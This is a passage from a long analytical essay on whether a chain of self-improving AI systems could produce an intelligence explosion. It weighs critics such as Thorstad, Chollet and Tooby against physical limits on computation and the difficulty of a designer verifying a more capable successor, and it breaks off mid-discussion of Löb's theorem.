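McDermott had a converging series in mind when he objected to Chalmers, who replied that his own definitions exclude one. McDermott also saw little reason to think that machines far more capable than people are possible. Chalmers answered that the space of possible computations is vast, and that it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to its limits. The technology writer Kevin Kelly takes the opposite view in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, asking what evidence we have that the limit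 isn't us. Go provides some evidence, since AlphaGo Zero went well beyond the best human players. But one game is weak evidence about intelligence in general, and even if minds above the human level are possible, a chain of successors may not reach them.

Chalmers adds that speed and numbers might be enough even if the algorithms can't get much better. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a team of the same size would have to work that many times faster than people do. Most of the project's workers were building and running enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking alone would not have done that work in a second.

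### How much growth the critics doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that machines may approach the human level. But he doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than ours.

He starts by arguing that anyone who predicts growth like this needs very strong evidence, because such growth is rare and seldom lasts. For example, world population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

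The faster the growth a forecast predicts, the more evidence it needs. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad is right to ask for a great deal of evidence before believing in growth like that. A chain of successors that improved by a few percent a year would be much less extraordinary, since economies have grown at about that rate for more than a century.

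### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By the 2000s, the same amount yielded less than one.

His main source is a study by four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split growth into two factors:

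growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in computer chips by the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, or grown by about 35% a year. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing total research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014, this number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold.

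Growth can therefore stay steady while research productivity falls. If each researcher contributes one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate and there are 18 times as many researchers, the growth rate doesn't change. Growth slows only if research effort stops rising fast enough to offset the fall in productivity.

The figure of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. The main estimates range from 8, the most conservative, to 26, the broadest. Counting only Intel gives 347, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971. All the estimates point in the same direction, and Bloom and colleagues found the same trend in most other places they looked. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold. One exception was cancer research, where productivity rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas may get easier to find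 for a while.

These results don't imply a ceiling. Bloom and colleagues describe the decline with the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S,

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. For the whole economy they estimate β at 3.4, so each doubling of A makes further growth more than ten times harder. For chips β is only 0.2, and each doubling makes the next about 15% harder. Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density, is a favourite example of diminishing returns, yet it has the smallest positive β in their summary.

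If S stays constant, A still grows without limit in this equation, but more and more slowly. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, an increase of about three-million-fold. With research effort fixed at its 1971 level and β at 0.2, it would still have risen about 1,000-fold.

Thorstad says AI researchers couldn't escape the decline, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking for them. He allows that machines would be better than people at keeping track of a large body of knowledge, which would remove one cause of falling productivity. But AI could also change how fast effort grows. People take decades to raise and train, whereas a laboratory can make as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers can run. If S rose in proportion to A, the growth rate would vary as A^(1−β), so growth would accelerate if β were below 1 and slow down if it were above 1.

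*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works this out in a more detailed model that also assumes ideas get harder to find. In that model, growth explodes if and only if r*, a measure of the returns to research, is greater than 1, since each extra percent of cumulative research then raises the growth rate by r* − 1 percent. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already allow for falling research productivity. The disagreement is over how quickly it falls for AI, which can't be determined from data on chips and corn. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

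### Harder by what measure?

A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that it is odd to expect exponential growth at all. By its count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s. It's hardly surprising that adding another 32 million times the original density took more researchers than the first doubling. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

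The distinction matters for Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who assumed that recalcitrance, the effort needed for a given improvement, is inversely proportional to a system's intelligence. To support this, Bostrom supposed that systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, and concludes that a given hardware improvement now takes more effort than it used to.

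But Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Doubling a chip's density took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, but it added about three million times as many transistors, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. For chips, correcting Bostrom's mistake about effort makes little difference to his assumption. Thorstad's better objection is that doubling the transistors doesn't double the intelligence.

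### Thirty-three million times the transistors

The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad writes that if intelligence had grown by the same factor, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power had grown exponentially but performance had improved only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of underground oil reservoirs.

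Even some advocates of rapid progress have described it this way. When Kelly asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil answered that each additional level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. He expected ability to rise one level at a time.

The problem with this evidence is again that it depends on the choice of scale. In chess and Go, "linear" means a steady rise in Elo rating, which is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his critics to name a plausible measure on which performance improves exponentially, and the odds of winning are such a measure. Nobody has shown whether they or Elo ratings better measure intelligence.

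Weather forecasting is better evidence for Walsh's view. Small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially as a forecast extends further ahead, so each extra day requires measurements about one and a half times as precise. This difficulty comes from the atmosphere itself, so a more intelligent forecaster would face it too. Walsh mentions a general version of this idea, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", according to which problems may get harder faster than the systems working on them improve.

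Linear progress has no built-in ceiling. A chain that starts at 100 and gains 10 points per generation fails Chalmers's proportionality condition, but it still reaches 1,000 after 90 generations. A shortage of computing power is what would stop it. If each generation took twice as much computing as the one before, the 90th would take about 6 × 10²⁶ times as much as the first. Thorstad's figures are probably best used to explain how a chain could run out of resources even though nothing in principle prevents the next improvement. However, better algorithms could reduce the computing required, and finding them is part of a designer's job. We can't estimate the size of that reduction from hardware figures alone.

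### Bottlenecks

Thorstad also argues that a single slow step can hold up a whole process. If engineers cut nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time to almost nothing but can't shorten the remaining tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times faster. Improving AI involves many steps, including mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. He adds that hardware designers are running into physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

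Yudkowsky answers a similar argument in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the institute where he works. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who still use ordinary computers. Because they would have to wait for experiments, he guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold. His example illustrates how a bottleneck can remove most of a speed-up and still leave a large one.

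He also thinks that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy didn't stop growing when one resource or another became scarce. Kelly is less hopeful. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism", and points out that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking. That takes experiments, and many experiments on living things can't be sped up. This would slow a chain that depended on such experiments, but it wouldn't by itself limit how capable the machines became.

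### The evidence from Turing

Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality was the difference between Turing, who could design a computer, and an average person, who couldn't. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Critics can accept that gains were proportionate then and still expect them to shrink. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, a short account of Thorstad's paper, treats this as the main problem with Chalmers's argument.

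The objection is sound, because Chalmers needs proportionality to last for many generations, even if not forever, and one early success can't show that it does. But Thorstad's evidence has a similar limitation. It covers how human researchers have fared over several decades with chips, drugs and crops, and in none of these cases did the product itself do much of the research.

Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with skill at design. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, a machine could be more intelligent than its makers without being a better designer. Chalmers can restate his argument entirely in terms of design skill, but then he needs the difference in design skill between Turing and an average person to be small. Thorstad replies that Turing's achievement is good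 evidence that the difference was large.

### Chollet on environment and culture

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the software library Keras, argued in 2017 that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on a misunderstanding of intelligence. He saw the brain as only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He noted that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire language or other human abilities, and that a clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". Improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt achieves little if everything else stays the same.

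He argued that a superior brain isn't enough to give someone exceptional power over the world, since people with exceptionally high IQs don't have such power. He thought civilization as a whole will create AI more intelligent than a person, but that no individual person or AI could build something greater than itself. He also argued that science, the closest thing we have to a self-improving intelligence, advances at a steady pace despite its growing resources. By his account, physics made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950.

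Intelligence depends on culture, but a machine doesn't have to grow up in one to benefit from it. Language models have absorbed a great deal of human culture as text. Yudkowsky uses Go to show that a machine can also learn some skills without human culture. People learn the game from stronger players and centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero learned it in three days without either. However, the rules of Go supply a complete environment with clear results. In science or engineering, a better mind still needs problems and feedback from outside itself, and to that extent Chollet is right.

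The argument from high IQs is weaker. Yudkowsky points out that all human brains have much the same design and size, so we can learn little from the differences between people about what a very different mind could do. Someone who studied only the cleverest chimpanzees could wrongly conclude by the same reasoning that no ape would ever walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but blames human institutions and brains that can't hold everything a field has learned. He rejects Chollet's broader claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice, and cites world economic output, which has. The figures from Bloom and colleagues partly support both men, because the US economy did grow exponentially, but only with 23 times as much research effort.

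Chollet seems to still hold the essay's main points. His website lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion", although it first circulated with "impossibility" in the title. In a later interview on the AI Podcast, he said that recursive self-improvement is "absolutely a real thing" but typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. On the podcast Mindscape, while he still worked at Google, he argued that language models would never be truly intelligent but that other approaches to AI might get there. That argument applies only to language models, so it doesn't rule out a chain of other kinds of machines.

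### Where the comparison with teachers holds

The parody that Chalmers heard in Berkeley is worth taking seriously, because human culture is a chain of teachers. Teachers have trained better teachers for thousands of years, with enormous results, but no "teaching explosion" followed. The gains came mostly from adding to what each generation could learn. Pupils start with much the same brains as their teachers had, and each has to learn everything from the beginning.

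The comparison with teaching therefore holds best for an AI system that can choose what its successor studies but cannot change the size or structure of the successor's network. A chain of such systems would probably run into diminishing returns, as teaching does. The comparison is weaker when the designer can also change the network, and it fails for copying, because engineers can copy what one machine has learned into a million others in far less time than it takes to teach a single child.

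### Tooby's iron law

A designer that gets better at designing might also get worse at other things. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2015) proposed that a program that makes a mind intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. He thought it was a delusion to treat intelligence as a single substance that a mind can have more or less of. He also thought there could be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that adding transistors wouldn't produce one.

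If the law held strictly, getting better at design couldn't improve every other ability too. Successive machines could become excellent at designing machines like themselves but useless at medicine or diplomacy. Since designing AI takes several skills, a gain in one of them might even make the next designer worse overall.

A simple example of Yudkowsky's suggests that the law isn't strict. Suppose a program has to predict a biased coin. One program always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Another counts the results so far and estimates the probability of heads as

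(heads + 1) / (total tosses + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the general program puts the chance of heads at 151/227, or about 67%. On the specialist's own coin, it does slightly worse than the specialist at first but nearly as well after a couple of hundred tosses, and it does far better on most other coins. It still can't detect that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, so Tooby is right that it has blind spots. But a broader program can have fewer of them without being much worse at anything.

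Yudkowsky used the example against Chollet, who had cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. The theorem is true, but most possible problems have no pattern, and the real world is full of patterns.

Tooby didn't think his law prevented broad intelligence. Evolution achieved it by bundling many specialised programs that together covered more and more problems. He expected engineers to do the same, and thought evolution had explored only a tiny part of the possibilities. The difficulty is getting the programs to work together, because something has to decide which one to trust on each problem and translate between them. Ten programs form 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred form 4,950, so adding abilities could become steadily harder. Language models are evidence against the stronger part of his claim, since one training method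 has produced systems that can translate, write software and help prove theorems.

### What the critics deny

Ewert denies that any machine can build one more intelligent than itself. Most of the critics in this section make weaker claims. McDermott allows that machines may somewhat exceed people, but doubts that a chain of successors could go much further. Walsh says only that such a chain could have a limit, so an explosion isn't guaranteed even if each machine can improve on itself. Kelly thinks every dimension of intelligence has a limit, which may be close to the human level, and expects new kinds of mind rather than a single series of ever more intelligent ones. Tooby objects to the idea of a single scale of intelligence, and expected engineers to go on building new kinds.

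Chollet denies that a lone AI could build something more capable than itself, but he expects civilization to use each generation of AI to build more capable ones. He therefore accepts that successive generations can keep improving if the designer is a laboratory or a whole society, but he rejects an intelligence explosion. Thorstad also argues against sustained, accelerating growth, which he considers improbable but not physically impossible. He calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and his arguments do not rule out growth that slow.

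## How much room physics leaves for improvement

Successors couldn't keep improving forever, even at only 2% a year, because a computer with a finite size and energy supply can do only a finite amount of computation. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes that people sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence.

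A similar claim is that a smart enough designer could improve a computing system all the way up to its physical limits. For this to be true, the limits have to be far above today's systems, a series of workable designs has to lead up to them, and some designer in the chain has to be able to find each one. Physics is mainly useful for working out how high the limits are.

### The cost of erasing a bit

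An ordinary computer loses information as it works. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which.

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that losing information has a minimum cost in energy. Seth Lloyd of MIT explains the reasoning in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). The laws of motion never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. So if a bit disappears from a computer's memory, the difference between 0 and 1 must survive somewhere else, for example in the random motion of nearby molecules. That motion is heat, and for each erased bit the energy E that becomes heat is at least

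E ≥ kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.693.

At room temperature, about 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. A device with the same power supply could therefore erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

A colder computer could erase more bits with the same energy, but on Earth a refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the cooling saved. In deep space, at about 3 K, cooling would take no energy, and the limit on bits erased per joule would be about 100 times higher than on Earth.

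Existing chips use far more energy than this limit requires. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), switching a single logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the minimum for erasing a bit. A calculation with two 16-bit numbers takes about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Reading one of those numbers from main memory takes more than 500 times as much energy as the calculation, so engineers could save a lot of energy by moving data less, as well as by improving the gates.

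### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing bits, and a computer doesn't have to erase them. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because its output determines its input. Von Neumann was wrong when he speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy.

In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation with reversible operations. One suitable gate takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and both inputs are still there.

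But the leftover inputs pile up in memory. Bennett solved this by computing the answer, copying it into blank memory, and then running the computation backwards, which returns the leftover bits to their starting values without erasing them. This roughly doubles the number of steps and requires extra memory.

Lloyd reports that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than conventional ones. But some erasure is unavoidable in practice, because every real computer makes mistakes. Correcting a mistake means erasing the information about what went wrong, which dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit. Landauer's bound is therefore a ceiling for computers that work the way ours do, and we don't know how far a reliable reversible computer could exceed it.

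### The most a kilogram of matter could do

Another limit applies to reversible computers as well. In the early 1960s the mathematician Hans Bremermann conjectured that no system, living or artificial, can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. He combined E = mc², which gives the most energy a mass could supply, with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which he took to limit how many distinct signals that energy could carry in a given time.

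Lloyd mentions that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle. Lloyd's own calculation uses a later theorem, by which a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The system can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second. One kilogram of matter contains mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

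An engineer could not aim for either figure. Lloyd's one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" would have to turn all of its matter into energy and control that energy perfectly to reach his limit. He compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would require an energy flow of about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the total output of the Sun. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach such limits.

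He also estimates, more conservatively, that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second if each atomic nucleus stored one bit and the bits changed as fast as ordinary electromagnetic forces allow. But if each operation erased a bit at room temperature, the computer would need more than 100 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Almost all of its operations would therefore have to be reversible, and nobody knows how to build such a machine.

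### Brains and chips

It is more useful to compare existing computers with the human brain, the one system we know to have human intelligence. Researchers usually measure computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. The brain doesn't work this way, so they ask how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what a brain does.

For *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the computing power needed. One method estimates what it would take to model the brain's cells and connections in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. His full report for the foundation Open Philanthropy puts this at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough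 to match the brain.

Another of Carlsmith's methods uses Landauer's bound. If each FLOP erases at least one bit, a 20-watt brain can do the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than this, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive, and not all the experts he spoke to accepted it. The limit is seven million times his central figure, so it does little to narrow the range.

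If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Current chips get about 10¹³, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), so a chip that matched the brain would need about 100 watts. With Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the brain, the chip would need between 1 and 10,000 watts, so we can't tell whether chips are already more efficient than brains or hundreds of times less efficient.

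The online essay *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that each brain-sized AI system would need about a kilowatt of power, and that a thousand of today's graphics chips would be roughly enough to run a thousand such systems. On that view, engineers have the hardware but don't know the brain's algorithms. Good's ultraintelligent machine might then be possible on existing hardware, if someone could work out what to run on it.

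### Forethought's estimate of the distance left

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has estimated how far AI could progress before physical limits stopped it. The group measures this in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were more hardware. Halving the computing a program needs for the same result doubles the effective compute.

| Source of improvement | Possible increase |
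|---|---|
| Better software | about 10¹² |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200 |
| Better chips, up to Landauer's bound | about 10⁶ |
| More chips, powered by energy captured on Earth | about 10⁵ |
| More chips, powered by all of the Sun's energy | about 10¹⁴ |

These factors multiply, so software and chip technology together could give a 10¹⁸-fold increase. Adding chip production would raise this to 10²³ with energy captured on Earth, or 10³² with the Sun's whole output. Forethought calls this a rough research note and warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits.

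The chip estimate starts from Landauer's bound, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Forethought assumes that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, because two 8-bit numbers go in, only one comes out, and the steps in between lose a little more. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about three million times what chips manage now. Ten erasures is optimistic for ordinary circuits. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, one for each pair of digits, followed by dozens of adders, so it probably erases hundreds of bits. This would reduce the estimate by a factor of ten or more but still leave a great deal of room for improvement.

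*Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that the number of computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a total increase of about a trillionfold. A further three-million-fold increase would take about 34 years at that rate.

The software estimate is the largest and the least certain. Forethought estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP, and it guessed, before OpenAI had released a GPT-6, that training such a model would take 10²⁹ FLOP. If the two ended up about equally capable, the person would have learned 10⁵ times more efficiently. Forethought then multiplies this by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ to account for better algorithms than the brain's and better lessons than people get, since people spend little of their lives on concentrated study. The total is between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

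The lifetime figure of 10²⁴ FLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second multiplied by 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Using Carlsmith's whole range for that rate widens the software estimate to between 10⁷ and 10¹⁷. The extra factor for improving on the brain is also mostly judgment, because nobody has built a system that learns even as efficiently as a person.

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, is more doubtful about software. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of artificial minds with a fixed amount of computing power and finds it implausible that better algorithms alone could produce an intelligence explosion. He doesn't offer a calculation, so his doubt is hard to weigh against Forethought's rough calculation.

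The building that houses a particular AI system will limit it sooner than fundamental physics will. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives upper limits on how fast a system could improve from its site's power, cooling and data connections. A one-gigawatt data centre with today's chips could perform at most about 10²² FLOP per second, or ten million times Carlsmith's central figure for one brain. If its chips reached Forethought's version of Landauer's bound, the same power would allow about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP per second.

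### What ten billion times more computing buys

A large increase in effective compute doesn't necessarily produce a large increase in ability. For example, a chess program that searches every line of play faces about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking d moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, therefore means examining about 35ᵈ positions. With 35 times as much compute, the program can look only one move further ahead.

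Ten years of the growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues discuss would multiply it by 10¹⁰. For a full search, the extra depth this buys is

log(10¹⁰) / log(35) = 10 / 1.54 ≈ 6.5 moves.

Even Forethought's figure of 10³², with the Sun powering every chip, would cover only about 21 moves of chess, and a game often lasts 80 or more. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Earth formed, would have processed around 10⁹² bits, far fewer than Shannon's estimate of 10¹²⁰ possible chess games.

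Good chess programs don't search every position. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw, and then sees that a different move would allow the opponent to win. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program looks at the best moves first, this trick reduces the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root, so 10¹⁰ times more computing lets it search 13 moves further ahead instead of 6.5.

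Good judgment about what to search saves even more. Go has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, so a full search two moves deep would examine about 62,500 positions. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations per move during training and still became far stronger than any person. Genewein and colleagues argue that giving a full search more computing power fails on almost every realistic problem, and that breakthroughs have come from making the search more efficient.

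However, a better method may not change this pattern. If a program's judgment were so good that it had to consider only three moves in each position, 10¹⁰ times more computing would let it look about 21 moves further ahead instead of 6.5, but each additional move would still triple the work.

For some problems, a better method removes the explosion. Suppose a driver in a city laid out as a square grid wants the quickest route to a corner 20 blocks east and 20 blocks north, driving only east or north. There are about 138 billion such routes. But the quickest route to any junction passes through the junction just to the west or just to the south, so a program can start at the driver's corner and work out the best time to each junction from the times for those two neighbours. It needs to do this for only 441 junctions.

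Nobody knows how many important problems have a shortcut like this. The most famous open question in computer science, known as P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe it can't. But Genewein and colleagues point out that results about difficulty often concern the worst case, and that approximate methods can do well in practice. So we can't tell from physical limits alone how capable a machine could become, since that also depends on which shortcuts exist.

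### A highest possible intelligence

Hutter asks whether intelligence itself has a maximum. It clearly would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, because perfect play is easy to learn and no mind there could be more intelligent than one that plays perfectly. In a world of chess, where perfect play is out of practical reach, players could keep getting closer to the maximum without reaching it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

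For the real world, Hutter uses a measure that he developed with Shane Legg. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is any computable world that responds to an agent's actions and gives it rewards. The intelligence of an agent a is

Υ(a) = sum over all environments e of 2^(−K(e)) × V(a, e),

where V(a, e) is the reward that the agent can expect in environment e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(e) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(e)) gives simple environments more weight.

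An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, starts by giving simpler ones higher probabilities, and updates those probabilities as it observes more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs, including ones that never halt. But a series of computable agents could come closer and closer to AIXI's score.

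Hutter gives two reasons why this upper bound might not rule out an intelligence explosion, as it at first seems to. People may be so far below the maximum that a climb towards it would look like an explosion to them. Near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which agent wins a contest, just as a fraction of a second decides a race.

No one knows where people stand on this scale. Like Chalmers, Hutter sees no good argument that humans are near the top, but he can't rule it out: "Maybe we are already near-optimal goal achievers". If so, more advanced machines would differ from us mainly in speed and how much information they had. People could then record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it.

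The measure can't settle this, because nobody can calculate a person's score. It is also an average over all computable worlds, most of which have nothing to do with medicine, engineering or anything else people care about. Hutter proved that his definition has a maximum, but a small gap on that scale might still include the whole difference between today's science and the science of a thousand years from now.

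### Lower ceilings and missing paths

A chain could also stop well below any of these limits. Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program on the same hardware. Training data may lack information about skills that people can't put into words. Systems may become too large or complicated to improve, or a chain may stall because of a weakness in the first AI.

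Forethought's figures for chips show how there might be no path to an improvement that physics allows. Engineers can see how to make chips about 200 times more efficient than today's. Reaching Landauer's bound would take a further factor of about 15,000 and a different technology that nobody has yet made to work. As in the problem of the low hill, a designer who accepts only immediate improvements will never develop that technology if its first versions are worse than the chips they have to replace.

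Finding the best design can be impossible even when we know it exists. Every string of symbols has a shortest program that prints it, but no designer that is itself a computer program can find that shortest program for every string. Suppose one could. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order, uses the designer to find the shortest program for each, and prints the first string whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits. If the designer's code is small enough, our whole program takes up less than a billion bits, so it is shorter than the shortest program for the string it prints, which is a contradiction. For a larger designer, the same argument works with a larger number.

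If we also require the program to finish within a fixed time, a designer could in principle try every possible program. But there are about 10³⁰¹ programs that are 1,000 bits long, and at one operation each, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would need around 10²⁵⁰ seconds to go through them. So for at least some kinds of design, even the smartest designer could not always reach the limit. But a chain doesn't need the best possible successor at each step, only a better one and some way of telling that it is better.

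## Whether a designer can judge a successor better than itself

If Ashby could have predicted every move of a chess program, he could have played those moves himself, and the program would not have outplayed him. So no designer can check a more capable successor by working out in advance everything it will do. The designer may still be able to predict the outcome, just as someone who can't predict any of a champion's moves against a beginner can be quite sure that the champion will win.

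Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of MIRI discussed this problem in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who observed that nobody can say exactly what a mind cleverer than their own will do. A designer can still accept a successor because of a proof that it will do better, or because it does better in tests.

### A machine that changes only what it can prove

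The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the purest version of the first approach in 2003. His paper *Goedel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, but does so only after proving that the rewrite will help. It works like this:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. These are formal statements about its hardware, its own initial software, its environment and its goal, which takes the form of a number to be made as large as possible (the utility).
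2. A proof searcher runs alongside the problem solver and derives theorems from the axioms. In Schmidhuber's short summary in *2006* (2007), it works through pairs that each consist of a proof and a program.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that running the program now gives a higher expected utility than carrying on without it.
4. When it finds one, the machine runs the program, which may replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

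Step 3 compares making the rewrite now with carrying on, which includes continuing the search and making any better rewrite that the searcher might find later. A proof therefore shows that making this change now is better than waiting for a different one. This is why Schmidhuber calls the rewrites globally optimal. If the axioms are true, no accepted rewrite can leave the machine stuck at a local optimum that it would have done better to avoid.

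*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) says it is impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system will improve it. The paper gives the example of a program that writes software and might gain a tool for running tests. The tool could help the program, or it could confuse a language model whose training suited a different setup, and nobody knows how to prove which will happen.

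A designer's ability to judge successors is also limited in principle. Rice's theorem, a close relative of the halting theorem, implies that no program can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour meets a given standard. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conclude that no procedure can judge every possible successor. But a designer doesn't have to judge them all. It can ignore the successors it can't assess and choose among the rest, though it will miss some good ones.

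### Löb's theorem

Even a designer with unlimited time to look for proofs runs into trouble if its successor will also act on proofs. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the arithmetical statement that T proves φ. A designer that reasons in T would like to prove □φ → φ for every statement φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed what this would take:

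if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove that a proof of φ would make φ true only when T can already prove φ. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

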